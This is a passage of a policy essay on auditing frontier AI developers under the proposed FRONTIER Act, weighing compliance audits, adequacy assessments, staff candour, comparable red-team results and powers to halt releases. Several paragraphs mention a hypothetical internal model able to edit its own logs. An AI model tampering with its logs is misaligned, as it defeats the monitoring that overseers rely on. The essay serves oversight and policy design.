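Under the FRONTIER Act, the second developer could be in more legal trouble than the first. The U.S. House bill requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so nine days without the tests could cost up to $9 million. The first developer could receive a damning adequacy assessment and pay no fine. This difference could give companies another reason to promise very little.

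### Publicity and candour

Accountability depends on publicity, because customers and voters can't react to a broken promise they never hear about. But publicity can make employees less willing to talk. Homewood and colleagues write that employees may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or worry that a bad report will reduce their pay. They may also hold back because evidence that the company knew about a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence in court. However, the paper cites research suggesting that staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers.

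Staff candor matters less for a compliance audit, since much of the evidence is dated documents that exist whether or not staff will discuss them. It matters most for an audit meant to inform regulators, because documents may show that an internal model could edit its logs, but only the engineers can explain why they allowed it. A law could therefore require developers to publish the verdict on whether they kept their promises and keep the interviews confidential. Anonymity alone offers little protection to someone on a team of four, because colleagues can easily guess who said what.

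Homewood and colleagues also consider law firms as reviewers, partly because attorney-client privilege can protect what employees tell them. Employees might then speak very frankly. But a privileged review would be a poor basis for public accountability, because the company could use the same privilege to keep the findings from people it had harmed.

If the evidence stays secret, readers have to trust the auditor's conclusions. Buck calls turning private evidence into public conclusions "evidence-laundering," without meaning it as a criticism. METR tries to indicate which conclusions in a review depend on non-public evidence, so readers at least know which ones they cannot check.

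Auditors face a related choice when a company refuses to provide evidence. Buck points out that an assessor who gives only a best guess rewards companies for hiding bad news, while one who assumes the worst produces results that others can't treat as accurate. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates developers, initially gave Google a poor rating for security because the company had disclosed little about its practices, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible.

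Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without adequate justification. This suits the accountability rationale, since a company should not benefit from hiding its records. But officials planning rules need the most accurate estimate available. The auditor can record the missing evidence as a failure and give officials a separate, clearly labelled best guess.

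### Comparable results and new dangers

Differences in method can spoil a comparison between developers. Suppose that two models are equally safe, and each attempt to get past their safeguards has a 1% chance of success. One auditor makes 50 attempts and the other makes 500. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

50 attempts: 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

500 attempts: 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

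The first auditor will probably report that the safeguards held, and the second will almost certainly report that they failed. A fixed checklist that specified the number and type of attempts would prevent this disagreement.

With a checklist, developers also know exactly what to prepare for, and the list covers only the dangers its writers had in mind. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that there is little agreement about which risks matter most, and that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope as problems emerge. They point to penetration testing, in which hired hackers look for unexpected ways into a company's systems instead of working through a list.

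Buck argues that comparable results help put pressure on companies but also give a company more to lose by sharing private information with the assessor. A developer that expects to come last in a published ranking has a good reason to show the auditor as little as possible.

The best compromise is probably to ask every developer the same short list of questions and leave the auditor time to examine whatever seems most worrying. Officials could keep some questions the same for several years to follow trends and replace others as new dangers appear. The FRONTIER Act leaves more to the assessors. Each independent verification organization (IVO) would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, although the government would set minimum requirements. King suggests that the government's testing centre, CAISI, could supply shared methods, which would make the results easier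 to compare.

### The power to stop a release

If the main purpose of audits is public safety, finding a dangerous flaw may do little good when the developer can release the model anyway. The most direct remedy is to let the auditor stop the release.

But an auditor with that power would be doing a regulator's job. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a 30-day halt to its main business could put more than $800 million of revenue at risk. No company should lose that much because of one private firm's opinion, with no right of appeal. The auditor would need rules of evidence, a way to hear objections and protection from political pressure. Employees would also be more careful about what they told someone who could shut down their project.

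Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO can warn of a danger, but only the Secretary of Commerce can halt a model. A developer that receives a provisional order can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, and it can challenge a final order in court. This takes longer than letting the IVO halt a model itself, but it gives the decision to an official whom Congress and the courts can hold to account.

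A developer could also commit to delaying certain actions if a review finds that it has broken its framework, an option that Homewood and colleagues discuss. Even the most comprehensive version in their paper requires a delay only until the company complies in key areas. This seems sensible, since the second developer's mistake over date formats should not delay its next release. If the framework included this commitment, the next compliance auditor could check whether the company had kept it.

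### Two kinds of review in one law

The FRONTIER Act shows how one law could serve several purposes. It would subject large developers to compliance audits, and very large ones to adequacy assessments as well. King compares a compliance audit to glancing at a student's essay to check that it answers the question, and an adequacy assessment to judging whether the essay's arguments are sound. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

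The sponsors first proposed a single review. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports that their discussion draft, released before the bill, would have had a licensed IVO check both compliance and adequacy at every large developer. One team would have seen everything, without a second team having to read the same files. But scarce AI safety experts would have spent part of their time comparing test dates, which an ordinary auditor can do.

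Splitting the work also makes the results clearer. If the first hypothetical developer were very large, the public would read in one report that it had kept its promises and in another that its safeguards were inadequate. Both findings would be true, and together they would show that the promises were too weak. If the developer fell below the top tier, the public would see only the favourable report.

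The bill partly closes this gap by directing the new Under Secretary for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks. If those requirements made every developer protect its logs from its own models, a compliance auditor would have to check the logs too. But officials can write such a rule only for dangers they already know about.

Regulatory insight gets the least attention in the bill. The Under Secretary would receive the IVOs' assessments and could see the evidence behind them and order extra ones. But the Under Secretary's yearly report to Congress would only have to cover critical safety incidents, so nobody would have to compare the IVOs' findings across companies. Researchers would get only the redacted reports. A short clause requiring an anonymised yearly summary of all the assessments would correct much of this.

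Even with two kinds of review, a company's employees may not speak candidly, because they will know that the Under Secretary who receives the assessments also advises the Secretary on emergency orders. Congress could bar officials from using what employees say in interviews to fine the company, unless somebody had lied or hidden evidence. That would encourage employees to speak frankly, but it would also make some violations harder to punish.

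### If only one can pass

Legislators may not have the votes for all of this. In a negotiation, they are most likely to drop adequacy assessments, because these are expensive and the standard is disputed.

If Congress passed only the compliance audits, the first developer would still get a clean report. The federal audit would be close to the one Illinois already has, with higher possible fines and a lower revenue threshold, and would replace it if the clause overriding state audit laws survived. Supporters would still gain something, since companies would have to be honest about their promises and auditors would learn how frontier developers work.

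Requiring only the adequacy assessments would preserve more of the benefits. An assessor would discover most of the broken promises that matter for safety, because a safeguard that nobody follows isn't adequate. The second developer's harmless breach might go unreported, which would hurt accountability much more than safety. But this option depends more than the others on scarce experts and on agreement about how much risk is acceptable.

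A law that only collected information would probably be the easiest to pass, because no company could fail an audit. But it would not require the first developer to repair its logs, and customers would not learn whether either company had kept its commitments. Such a law makes sense if legislators firmly intend to use the information in a second law soon. Otherwise, officials could spend years collecting reports about flaws that no company has to fix.

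Legislators who can pass only a compliance audit could recover part of the loss by adding one sentence that requires auditors to tell the developer and the state about any serious danger they come across, even if the framework doesn't cover it. An auditor who saw that the internal model could edit its own logs would then have to report that.
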